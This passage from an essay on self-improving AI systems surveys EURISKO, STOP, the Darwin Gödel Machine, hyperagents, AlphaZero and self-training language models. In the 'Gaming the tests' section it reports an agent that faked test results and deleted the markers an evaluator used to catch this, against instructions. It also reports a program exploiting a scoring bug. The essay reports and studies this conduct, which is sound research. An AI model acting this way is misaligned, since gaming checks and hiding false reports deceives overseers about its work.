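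Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna were more sceptical. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), they compared Lenat's description of AM with what the program seemed to do. He described a simple, uniform procedure, but they found a good deal of special-purpose code, and some of the steps towards numbers looked as if he had written them with that result in mind. If they were right, Lenat had built part of the discovery into the seed program. He did not publish EURISKO's code, so other researchers could not check how much of its success came from the same kind of help.

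### A language model as the editor

A language model trained on a great deal of code largely solves the problem that stopped EURISKO. The changes it suggests to a long program usually make sense, because its training data includes examples of how people improve similar programs.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, describes an early system of this kind. Its seed code is a short "improver". Given a program and a measure of how well that program works, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one that scores highest. It then receives its own code as the program to improve. If *I*₀ is the first improver, *L* the language model and *û* the measure, each later improver is

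*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

The measure *û* scores an improver by how much it improves programs for other tasks. The assumption is that an improver good at this will also be good at improving itself, and that picking the best result in each round will lead to good results over many rounds.

The average result rose over successive rounds when the language model was GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5, although the seed code was the same. The improvers used well-known search methods such as genetic algorithms, which were presumably in GPT-4's training data. Showing the model the measure's source code worked better than describing the measure in English. One program exploited an error in the scoring code to get an "accuracy" of more than 1,000%. The paper notes that this isn't full recursive self-improvement, since the language model never changes.

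### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with programming tests and kept an archive of earlier versions. Their system works as follows:

1. The archive starts with one coding agent, a small Python program around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. The agent can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files.
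2. The system picks parents from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
3. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads a parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
4. The parent makes that improvement to a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
5. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts another 50, and on the main benchmark the strongest agents go on to 140 more.
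6. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The second step balances success against novelty. If an agent solves a fraction *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves a fifth of them has a weight of about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight also falls to 0.05, so the weaker agent is almost as likely to be the next parent.

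Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, the main one, asks for fixes to real problems in Python software, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. They also tested versions of the system with one part removed or changed. These are the best scores on the tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
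|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view selected lines of a file, replace specific text instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. The SWE-bench score was close to that of OpenHands, a leading open-source agent built by people, which scored 51.0% on the same tasks.

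The archive mattered most. Without it, a bad edit became the starting point for all later edits, and the agents hardly improved. As in Avida, the ancestors of the best agent included some that scored worse than their own parents.

The third row of the table is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. When the starting agent made all the edits, so that the improver stayed the same, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents do the editing added another 11. The improved agents were also better at editing, since 51.3% of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change. This is evidence of strong self-improvement, although more than half of the gain occurred without it.

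Each version in the comparison also ran for the same number of rounds, but the full system cost more. A run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without self-improvement or without the archive. The fixed improver could have run longer on the same budget, although its gains had already tapered off. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the ten-point difference there is probably not luck.

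The system stopped after a set number of rounds, still behind the best commercial agents. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have overtaken those agents in a longer run.

### Gaming the tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine reproduced EURISKO's problem in a side experiment. Claude sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result as ordinary text without running anything, for example that a set of tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues gave the system the task of stopping this. Their evaluator put markers in the record of every real command and looked for them in Claude's ordinary text, where they would show that the model was imitating a command.

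One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change the markers. It continued to make false reports, but the evaluator could no longer detect them. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting false reports from the text. The cheating happened even though the system could not see the functions that checked for markers, and it was more frequent when the system could see them.

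Cheating matters more in a self-improving program than in an ordinary one, because versions with high scores are more likely to be chosen from the archive as parents. A version that cheats successfully can therefore shape many later ones.

In the main experiment, o1 saw the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements, so it could have written answers to particular tasks into the agents. Zhang and colleagues inspected the records and changes and found no sign of this. The evolved agents also did better on tasks that weren't used in the search. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The best agent evolved on Polyglot gained less, scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

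SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be a poor measure. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Faulty tests would lower the first and last agents' scores alike, so they don't explain a rise from 20% to 50%. Memorised solutions might explain some of the rise if better tools helped the model use them. The rise is good evidence that the agents got better at the benchmark, but the exact figures are weaker evidence of how well they would handle new software.

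### Whether the improver got better

An agent's own score does not reliably predict how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore judges an agent by its *clade*, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's *clade metaproductivity* is the number of tasks that it and its descendants have solved, divided by the number they have attempted. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the machine's name to the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of clades.

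Suppose agent A solves 10 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 15 of 80, while agent B solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 48 of 80. A has the better score, but B's clade (B and its descendants) has solved 56% of its tasks and A's only 25%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually choose B as the next parent. Wang's 2018 model used a similar idea, that a program can be valuable for what it leads to.

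According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true clade measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate the measure from the few descendants it has tested. The measure helps find good improvers because an agent that edits badly tends to have weak descendants, but people designed the search rule, and the system does not change it.

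Both systems also rely on the fact that editing a coding agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at changing itself. Getting better at writing poems would not help an agent in this way. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 also follows a hand-written procedure for proposing changes, which no agent can alter.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this part editable too. A *hyperagent* is a single program in which a *task agent* does the work and a *meta agent* edits the whole program, including its own instructions. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, with 71% accuracy compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The starting agent scored zero on that task only because it gave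 its answers in the wrong format, so some of the early progress came from learning to follow the format.

The most useful experiment tested the changed improver on new material. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had developed while working on paper reviews and robot control, froze them, and gave each 50 attempts to build a program that marks solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. The results, as medians of five runs, were:

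- The original meta agent gained nothing.
- Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the earlier tasks also gained nothing.
- Evolved hyperagents produced markers that agreed with human experts on 63% of solutions.
- The evolved meta agent alone, paired with the original task agent, did almost as well, at 62%.
- The evolved task agent alone, with the original meta agent, reached only 10%.

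The gains in the improving procedure therefore carried over to a new subject. The evolved meta agents recorded each version's score and kept written notes on what had gone wrong. One note was that the previous change had made the reviewer accept 94% of papers and that the next version should correct for this.

However, the improvement did not continue indefinitely. When the original hyperagents could also edit their meta agents and had 200 rounds, they reached 61%. Hyperagents with a head start from the earlier tasks reached 64%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Evolved meta agents seem to have made the early gains much faster without clearly raising the level the system eventually reached.

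Gains were also small when the starting program was already good. The system started with an expert-built marker and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating or unbounded improvement, and point out that the tasks, the evaluation and the underlying language models stayed fixed. The rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed in their main experiments.

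### Evaluators that improve too

A fixed evaluator can limit improvement because the agents eventually pass nearly all its tests or because no good test exists. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

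The search runs in stages. In each stage, one fixed AI evaluator judges the agents' work while new evaluators develop in the same archive. At the end, the system tests the evaluators on human-labelled examples. A new evaluator replaces the current one only if it does better. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never mixes scores from different evaluators.

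Where tests already exist, as in programming, the evolving evaluator provides a second assessment. On DeepSWE, a newer programming benchmark, the best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks. A comparison system that combined hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel search, but kept its evaluators fixed, reached 75.0% and found no better agent in the rest of its run. The held-out DeepSWE percentages that Iacob and colleagues report are all whole multiples of 1/112, which suggests a test set of at most 112 tasks. If so, the two systems differed by at most eight tasks.

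Results are harder to judge where no objective test exists. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of research papers from the Red Queen system's best writer and 21.8% of those from the comparison system. But the strictest reviewer accepted only 5%, and the Red Queen system had itself produced one of the four reviewers. In proof writing, the best prover scored an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system built by people. This advantage disappeared when the Red Queen system's own grader was removed from the panel, leaving scores of 4.03 and 4.08. The prover also earned full marks less often than the system built by people.

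The evolving evaluators did correct one clear fault. The comparison system's reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time.

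Chen and colleagues require an open-ended system to change its own standard. The Red Queen system comes closer to this than its predecessors, but people supply the labelled examples and the rule for replacing evaluators. This human input makes the system harder to game, though the seed must then contain human judgements for each subject. The system's meta agents can also rewrite themselves, but the main comparisons measure how good the agents and evaluators became, not whether later meta agents were better at editing than the first.

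### The frozen model is part of the seed

The code that these systems rewrite is short, but their seed also includes the benchmarks, any human labels and the language models that do the editing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, those models are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including code.

The tests provided little new information. If 80 new agents each attempt 60 tasks, their pass-or-fail results come to 4,800 bits, a fifth of what a page of text can hold. The records of failed attempts contained more, but the knowledge of how to change a program sensibly after a failure came mostly from the models.

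Much of the performance depends on the underlying model. After 80 rounds of self-modification, the best Polyglot agent scored 30.7% with o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The original agent scored 32.0% when Zhang and colleagues replaced o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the evolved agent scored only 1.3 points higher with that model. The evolved SWE-bench agent transferred much better. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original agent.

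The DeepSWE results show a similar pattern within a single model. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, can spend more or less effort on reasoning before it answers. Iacob and colleagues ran it with a minimal scaffold and with the best scaffolds from the two searches:

| Reasoning effort | Minimal scaffold | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
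| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The Red Queen scaffold's advantage over the minimal one shrinks from 13.3 points at low effort to 2.7 at high effort, and the scaffold from the search with fixed evaluators loses its advantage. A better scaffold partly makes up for reasoning that the model could have done itself. However, the searches used low effort, and a search that used high effort might have found changes that help more at high effort.

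Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need less elaborate scaffolds on current benchmarks. They argue that external memory, parallel attempts and separate checks will still matter for harder work because a model cannot fully replace them. This is plausible, but the scaffold would then be a lasting aid to the model without removing the model's limits.

These experiments therefore support the conjecture's third premise, that a program can use its growing competence to improve the way it improves itself. They hardly test the first premise, that a short program is enough. EURISKO came closer to testing it, since everything it knew came from one person's rules, and it did much worse than the programs in these experiments.

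### Bringing training into the loop

The strongest reply to the frozen-model objection is that an agent that edits code could also edit the program that trains its successor's language model. Zhang and colleagues intended the Darwin Gödel Machine to allow this eventually, but left it out because training a foundation model takes so much computation. If they are right, the limits of these experiments come mainly from their computing budgets.

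The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a small version of part of such a loop in March 2026. In his repository, *autoresearch*, a coding agent edits a single file that defines a small language model and how to train it. The agent trains the model from scratch for five minutes on one graphics processor, then measures how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. If the number falls, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. A person writes the agent's instructions, and the agent may not change the code that prepares the data and calculates the score.

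Karpathy reported that changes from about two days of this work also sped up the training of a larger model. The time needed to reach the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. But the agent that did the research stayed the same, because it never learned from the results and the model it was training was far too small to replace it. For the improvement to become recursive, the system would have to train a model at least as good at research as the one that designed it, which would take vastly more computation than five minutes on one processor.

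Researchers disagree about how soon this could happen. Jeff Clune, a senior member of the Darwin Gödel Machine team, told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that he sees about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that Clune thinks solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such a system, so he has a financial interest in the idea.

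Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. He considers verification the main gap, because a system that can't check whether its last change was good may stall after one round. Jiang Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, cite research showing that language models stop improving after a few rounds when they revise their answers using only their own criticism, and that without reliable outside feedback they often make correct reasoning worse. Programming avoids much of this difficulty because a computer can run the tests. Karpathy's experiment does too, because its numerical score doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, but many other kinds of research have no such test.

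Adding training to the loop would answer the objection that the model is frozen, but the seed would still include the first model, which chose the early changes. The loop could still produce a small seed. If a large system discovered a training program of a few hundred lines that could reach general competence from random starting values, someone else could run that program without the system that found it. Finding the program would take a lot of computation, and whether the program counted as small would depend on how much human-written text it needed to learn from.

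## Short learning algorithms run at large scale

Coding agents can edit themselves because their language models can already program. A program that was short compared with the finished model trained each of those models, starting from random numbers. Large-scale machine learning is therefore the best test so far of the conjecture's first premise, that a short program can be enough. It also shows that much has to come from outside the program.

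### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go without seeing a single human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability for every move, along with an estimate of who will win. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start out random.
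2. Before each move, a search procedure runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly. The move it tries most often is usually much better than the network's own first choice.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to imitate the moves that the search preferred and to predict the actual winner.
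5. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far, it generates the next batch of games.

After 36 hours, the program overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A network of the same design that learned from human experts' moves was better at predicting those moves and played better at first, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day. A larger version trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Without the search, its network scored only 3,055. Even at the end of training, the search found much better moves than the network could pick by itself, so the network still had more to learn.

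Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a scoring method, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. The seed also contained a good deal of research on neural networks, but both parts are short to write down. A network design borrowed from image recognition added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more.

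The next version, AlphaZero, used one algorithm for three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training, and the leading program for shogi, or Japanese chess, in under two. It searched about a thousandth as many chess positions per second as Stockfish. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. But each game needed its own network, trained from scratch, and generating the training games took 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

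The rules of a board game are an almost ideal evaluator because they always identify the winner correctly and take very little computation to apply. They also make outside information unnecessary. All of AlphaZero's skill at chess follows from its code, the rules and some random numbers. DeepMind described a successor, MuZero, in *Nature* in 2020. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of looking them up in the rules and played about as well, though the real rules still determined who had won.

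Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, such as protein folding. DeepMind later predicted protein structures with AlphaFold 2. No set of rules can score a predicted structure the way the rules of Go score a game, and AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from structures that laboratories had measured over decades.

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that people had spent centuries building up knowledge of Go, and AlphaGo Zero became stronger by discarding all of it. He added that computer Go had gone from never beating a professional to far above human level in about two years, without any program redesigning itself. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. His argument is persuasive about Go, but most of what people know about the world doesn't follow from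 a page of rules.

### Where the gains levelled off

AlphaZero's progress doesn't accelerate, although part of its improver gets better during training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Every run climbed from random play and then flattened out. In between, the best networks gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computation, with no sudden jumps, so each equal gain in skill took ten times as much computation as the last.

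The best networks stopped improving on boards of up to 9 × 9 because they had reached perfect play, which took less than three hours on one gaming graphics card. The computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If that trend continued to 19 × 19, the size of a Go board, the same card would need nearly 100,000 years. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, where Elo rose with the logarithm of the computation.

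Some networks stopped improving long before they reached perfect play. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in checkers and the African game Oware, larger networks played better only up to a certain size and then got worse. Different training settings produced stronger Oware players, so the game wasn't the limit. Neumann and Gros think this happens because games of checkers and Oware lead to a fairly small set of endings. Late positions therefore appear very often in the training games, and large networks learn them well at the expense of early positions that matter more. A lack of computation didn't cause this failure, and a person had to notice it and try other settings.

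A highly rated program can also have serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also learned by self-play. They won without playing strong Go, by finding positions that KataGo badly misjudged. Professionals had apparently missed this weakness in years of using KataGo. Millions of games of self-play had not exposed it either, because KataGo never played the strange moves needed to reveal it.

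### Code, data and weights in a language model

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much of the argument applied equally well to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard design with a great deal of computation had again beaten more specialised programs. This time a single network could handle varied tasks such as translating, summarising and writing code, though it had learned from human writing instead of from its own games.

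Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat*, which he released in October 2025, makes it possible to compare the parts, because he published everything needed to train a small chatbot from scratch for about $100. His release notes give these sizes for the cheapest model:

| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Code | about 8,300 lines, or 334,000 characters |
| Text for the main stage of training | about 54 billion characters |
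| Learned weights | 561 million numbers, or 1.1 gigabytes at 2 bytes each |

The text is about 160,000 times as long as the code, and the weights take up more than 3,000 times as much space. The code would fill about 110 pages, including a web interface and tests, but the core is much shorter. In another of Karpathy's projects, *llm.c*, a single file of about 1,000 lines trains GPT-2 without any machine-learning library.

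Larger models widen the gap. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from 15.6 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), about 1,400 times as many as *nanochat* used. The code for such a run is also longer, mostly because it has to keep thousands of processors working together, but it is far less than 1,400 times as long.

Whether the seed is small therefore depends on whether the text counts as part of it. If the internet is instead part of the environment, like the books a child reads, then a short program has grown into a broadly competent system. This is the best available evidence for the first premise. But people wrote and chose the text. *nanochat* learns from a collection called FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only web pages that an automatic filter rates as educational. The filter's makers trained it on ratings by an earlier version of Llama,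 so a large trained model helped select the data for a program that appears to start from nothing.

Current training methods also need far more text than a person does. BabyLM, a competition for training models on child-sized amounts of language, limited training data to 100 million words, about what a child has heard by the age of 13. Llama 3.1 was trained on roughly a hundred thousand times as much. If Byrnes is right that the brain uses a better learning algorithm, some of that difference reflects how much better it is. Zador would attribute more of it to what a child inherits.

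No published system has yet become broadly competent from a short program without a large supply of human data.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps for a while and is satisfying, but a simpler method that makes better use of growing computing power eventually overtakes it. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and concluded that people should build in only the methods for discovering knowledge, not the knowledge itself.

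Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher, replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people designed the successful vision networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in a picture, and that people also have to collect and label the training examples. In his view, human ingenuity had moved to another part of the work. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, added that the lesson works best where data is plentiful, as in games with a perfect simulator, and less well where examples are hard to obtain.

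Language models use enormous amounts of computation, as Sutton recommended, but in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel he said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Karpathy answered that animals don't start from nothing either, since evolution gives a newborn zebra most of what it needs to run. He described training on internet text as a crude substitute for evolution.

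The code has stayed short and general, which supports Sutton's advice on how to write it. His advice to leave out human knowledge has less support, because the most general systems so far have absorbed more of it than any earlier systems.

### Programs that find learning algorithms

In all these systems, people wrote the learning rule. The third premise requires the system to modify that rule through its own learning, and some experiments have tried to do this directly.

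Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues took an extreme approach in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). Their search began with empty programs and evolved complete learning algorithms:

1. Every candidate has three parts. One sets up its memory, one makes a prediction, and one changes the memory after seeing the right answer. At first all three are empty.
2. Mutations insert, delete or alter single instructions. The instructions are basic mathematics, such as adding numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector, and none of them performs any learning.
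3. Each candidate trains on small tasks, such as telling two kinds of picture apart, and its accuracy on new examples is its score.
4. The search copies and mutates the best of a random group, and discards the oldest candidate in the population.

The search rediscovered simple linear models, then small neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Later programs added techniques that had taken researchers years to find, such as averaging the weights over time. At telling two classes of pictures apart, the best evolved algorithm was right about 84% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple hand-designed neural network.

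*AutoML-Zero* shows that blind variation can find gradient descent from almost nothing. But its networks were tiny by 2020 standards, and people supplied the three-part structure, a convenient set of instructions and thousands of tasks with known answers. The evolutionary search stayed the same throughout and never used the learning algorithms it found.

Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind got much further with a different method, published in *Nature* in 2025. They wanted a rule for *reinforcement learning*, in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards. Such a rule normally specifies what the agent should predict (for example, its future reward) and how to adjust its behaviour accordingly. Oh and colleagues used a second neural network, the *meta-network*, to determine both. It takes in the agent's actions, its predictions and the rewards that followed, then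 outputs targets for the agent to move towards. Some of the predictions have no fixed meaning in advance, so the meta-network can define them.

Many agents learn this way at once, in different games. The system then calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the rewards the agents later earned, and adjusts the meta-network so that agents trained with it earn more.

The rule learned from 57 Atari video games beat the best human-designed rules, including MuZero's, on those games. It also beat them on ProcGen, a set of games not used in training. When Oh and colleagues used 103 environments instead of 57, they got a rule that did better on other unseen tasks.

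This is good evidence for the third premise, because a machine improved a learning rule and the improvement carried over to new problems. People still designed the agents' networks, the kinds of prediction available, the games and the procedure that trained the meta-network, which is an ordinary hand-written learning rule. Oh and colleagues did not use the discovered rule to discover the next one, so the improvement was limited to one level. The discovered rule is itself a trained network, so its weights would count as part of the seed of any system that started with it.

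### Self-training without human examples

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied similar ideas to a language model, R1-Zero, which it trained with no human examples of reasoning. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems, and a program rewarded it when the final answer was right or the code passed its tests. On problems from AIME, an American competition for school students, its success rate rose from about 16% to over 70%. R1-Zero also learned to recheck its steps and try other approaches, though it still depended on problems written by people.

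*Absolute Zero*, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), removed those too. One language model invents programming puzzles and also solves them. A puzzle consists of a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. Running the program shows whether the model filled the gap correctly, so the computer that runs the code is the evaluator. If *r* is the share of the model's attempts that succeed, inventing the puzzle earns

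1 − *r*, or nothing if *r* is 0 or 1.

A puzzle that the model solves one time in eight therefore earns a reward of 0.875, while one that it always or never solves earns nothing. This favours puzzles that the model can only just solve, and they get harder as it improves. Zhao and colleagues provided only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

A 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen model for programmers practiced only on programming, but its average score on mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Its average on programming tests rose by 5 points. These results matched or beat those of similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

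The seed includes both the one-line example and the Qwen model, which had already been trained on trillions of tokens. Better-prepared models gained more from the same training. That training raised the combined average by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights respectively, but by only 3.2 points for a Llama model with 8 billion.

Other experiments suggest that some of this training brings out abilities that the model already has. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model at random, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Other families of models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models much more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but that the untrained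 versions solved more problems when both had hundreds of attempts. Researchers at Nvidia disagree with the general conclusion. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a small model for much longer and reported that it solved some kinds of puzzle that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. Both results may hold, since longer training could add new skills even if short training mostly brings out old ones.

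### The gap between generating and checking

Self-training works when a system can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right, and when it checks its answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 right and 18 wrong, so two-thirds of the accepted answers are right. Training on those could raise its accuracy from 40% to as much as 67%. If the checking stayed equally good, two more rounds could raise it to 86% and then 95%.

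The checking usually becomes less effective, because the wrong answers that remain are the ones it can't detect. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues called the difference in quality between the filtered and unfiltered answers the *generation–verification gap*. They found that the gap tends to grow with model size, but that repeated self-training closes it within a few rounds and makes the answers less varied. The gap was close to zero on questions of fact, since a model that hasn't learned the date of a treaty can't check it by further reasoning.

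In early attempts at self-correction, models could not judge their own answers well enough to improve them. When Jie Huang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its solutions to school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, and then to 89.0% after a second review. R1-Zero showed that this defect is not permanent by learning to recheck its steps, though it learned this from an evaluator that knew the answers.

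The same problem affects successors to *Absolute Zero* that work without a computer to check their answers. In *R-Zero* (2025), one copy of a model sets mathematics problems and another solves them, and the solver's most common answer counts as correct. Scores rose at first, but as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were right fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds. *SPICE* (2025), from researchers at Meta, addresses this by basing the questions on real documents that the answering copy cannot see. The gains were larger and steadier, but the method relies on human knowledge again.

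Checkers can also learn. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, human experts graded a set of proofs, and a model learned to grade new ones and to identify mistaken criticisms. A second model then learned to write proofs that the first would accept. In the last rounds of training, automatic grading replaced the experts entirely, and the checker continued to improve. The final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this method because a sufficiently careful reader can find any mistake in a proof from the text alone.

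### Model collapse

A loop that skips the checking may get worse rather than just stall. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. Rare words and facts disappeared first, and after several generations the text became nonsense, a failure they called *model collapse*. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, point out that model collapse would affect even a system that understood itself perfectly, because the fault is in the data.

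How serious this is depends on what happens to the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) worked out a simple case in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If every generation trains only on the output of the last, the error after *n* generations is *n* times that of the first. If each generation's output is instead added to everything that came before, the error is at most

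1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times that of the first, which never exceeds 1.65 however long the process continues. The collapse in Shumailov's experiment was also much milder when a tenth of the original text remained.

Keeping the old data prevents collapse but doesn't improve the model. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed that even a small share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting as the data set grows. For a self-improving program, the useful remedy is to discard bad outputs before training on them, which again requires a reliable check. AlphaZero trained for hours only on its own games without collapsing, because search improved on the network's moves and the results of the games, determined by the rules, corrected its predictions.

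### Bets on learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects, thinks the next large gains will come from systems that use little human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton argued that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know, and that high-quality human text is running out. They proposed agents that act in the world over months or years and learn from measurable results, such as a person's heart rate or the strength of a new material. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated around 100 million more by trial and error, while software checked every step.

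Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company says it wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge from its own experience, beginning with basic motor skills. TechCrunch reported in April 2026 that the company had raised $1.1 billion. Its plan is the industry's closest thing to a direct bet on the small-seed conjecture, although a short learning program could still need enormous computation and a very rich simulated world. If people have to design that world, it will count as part of the seed.

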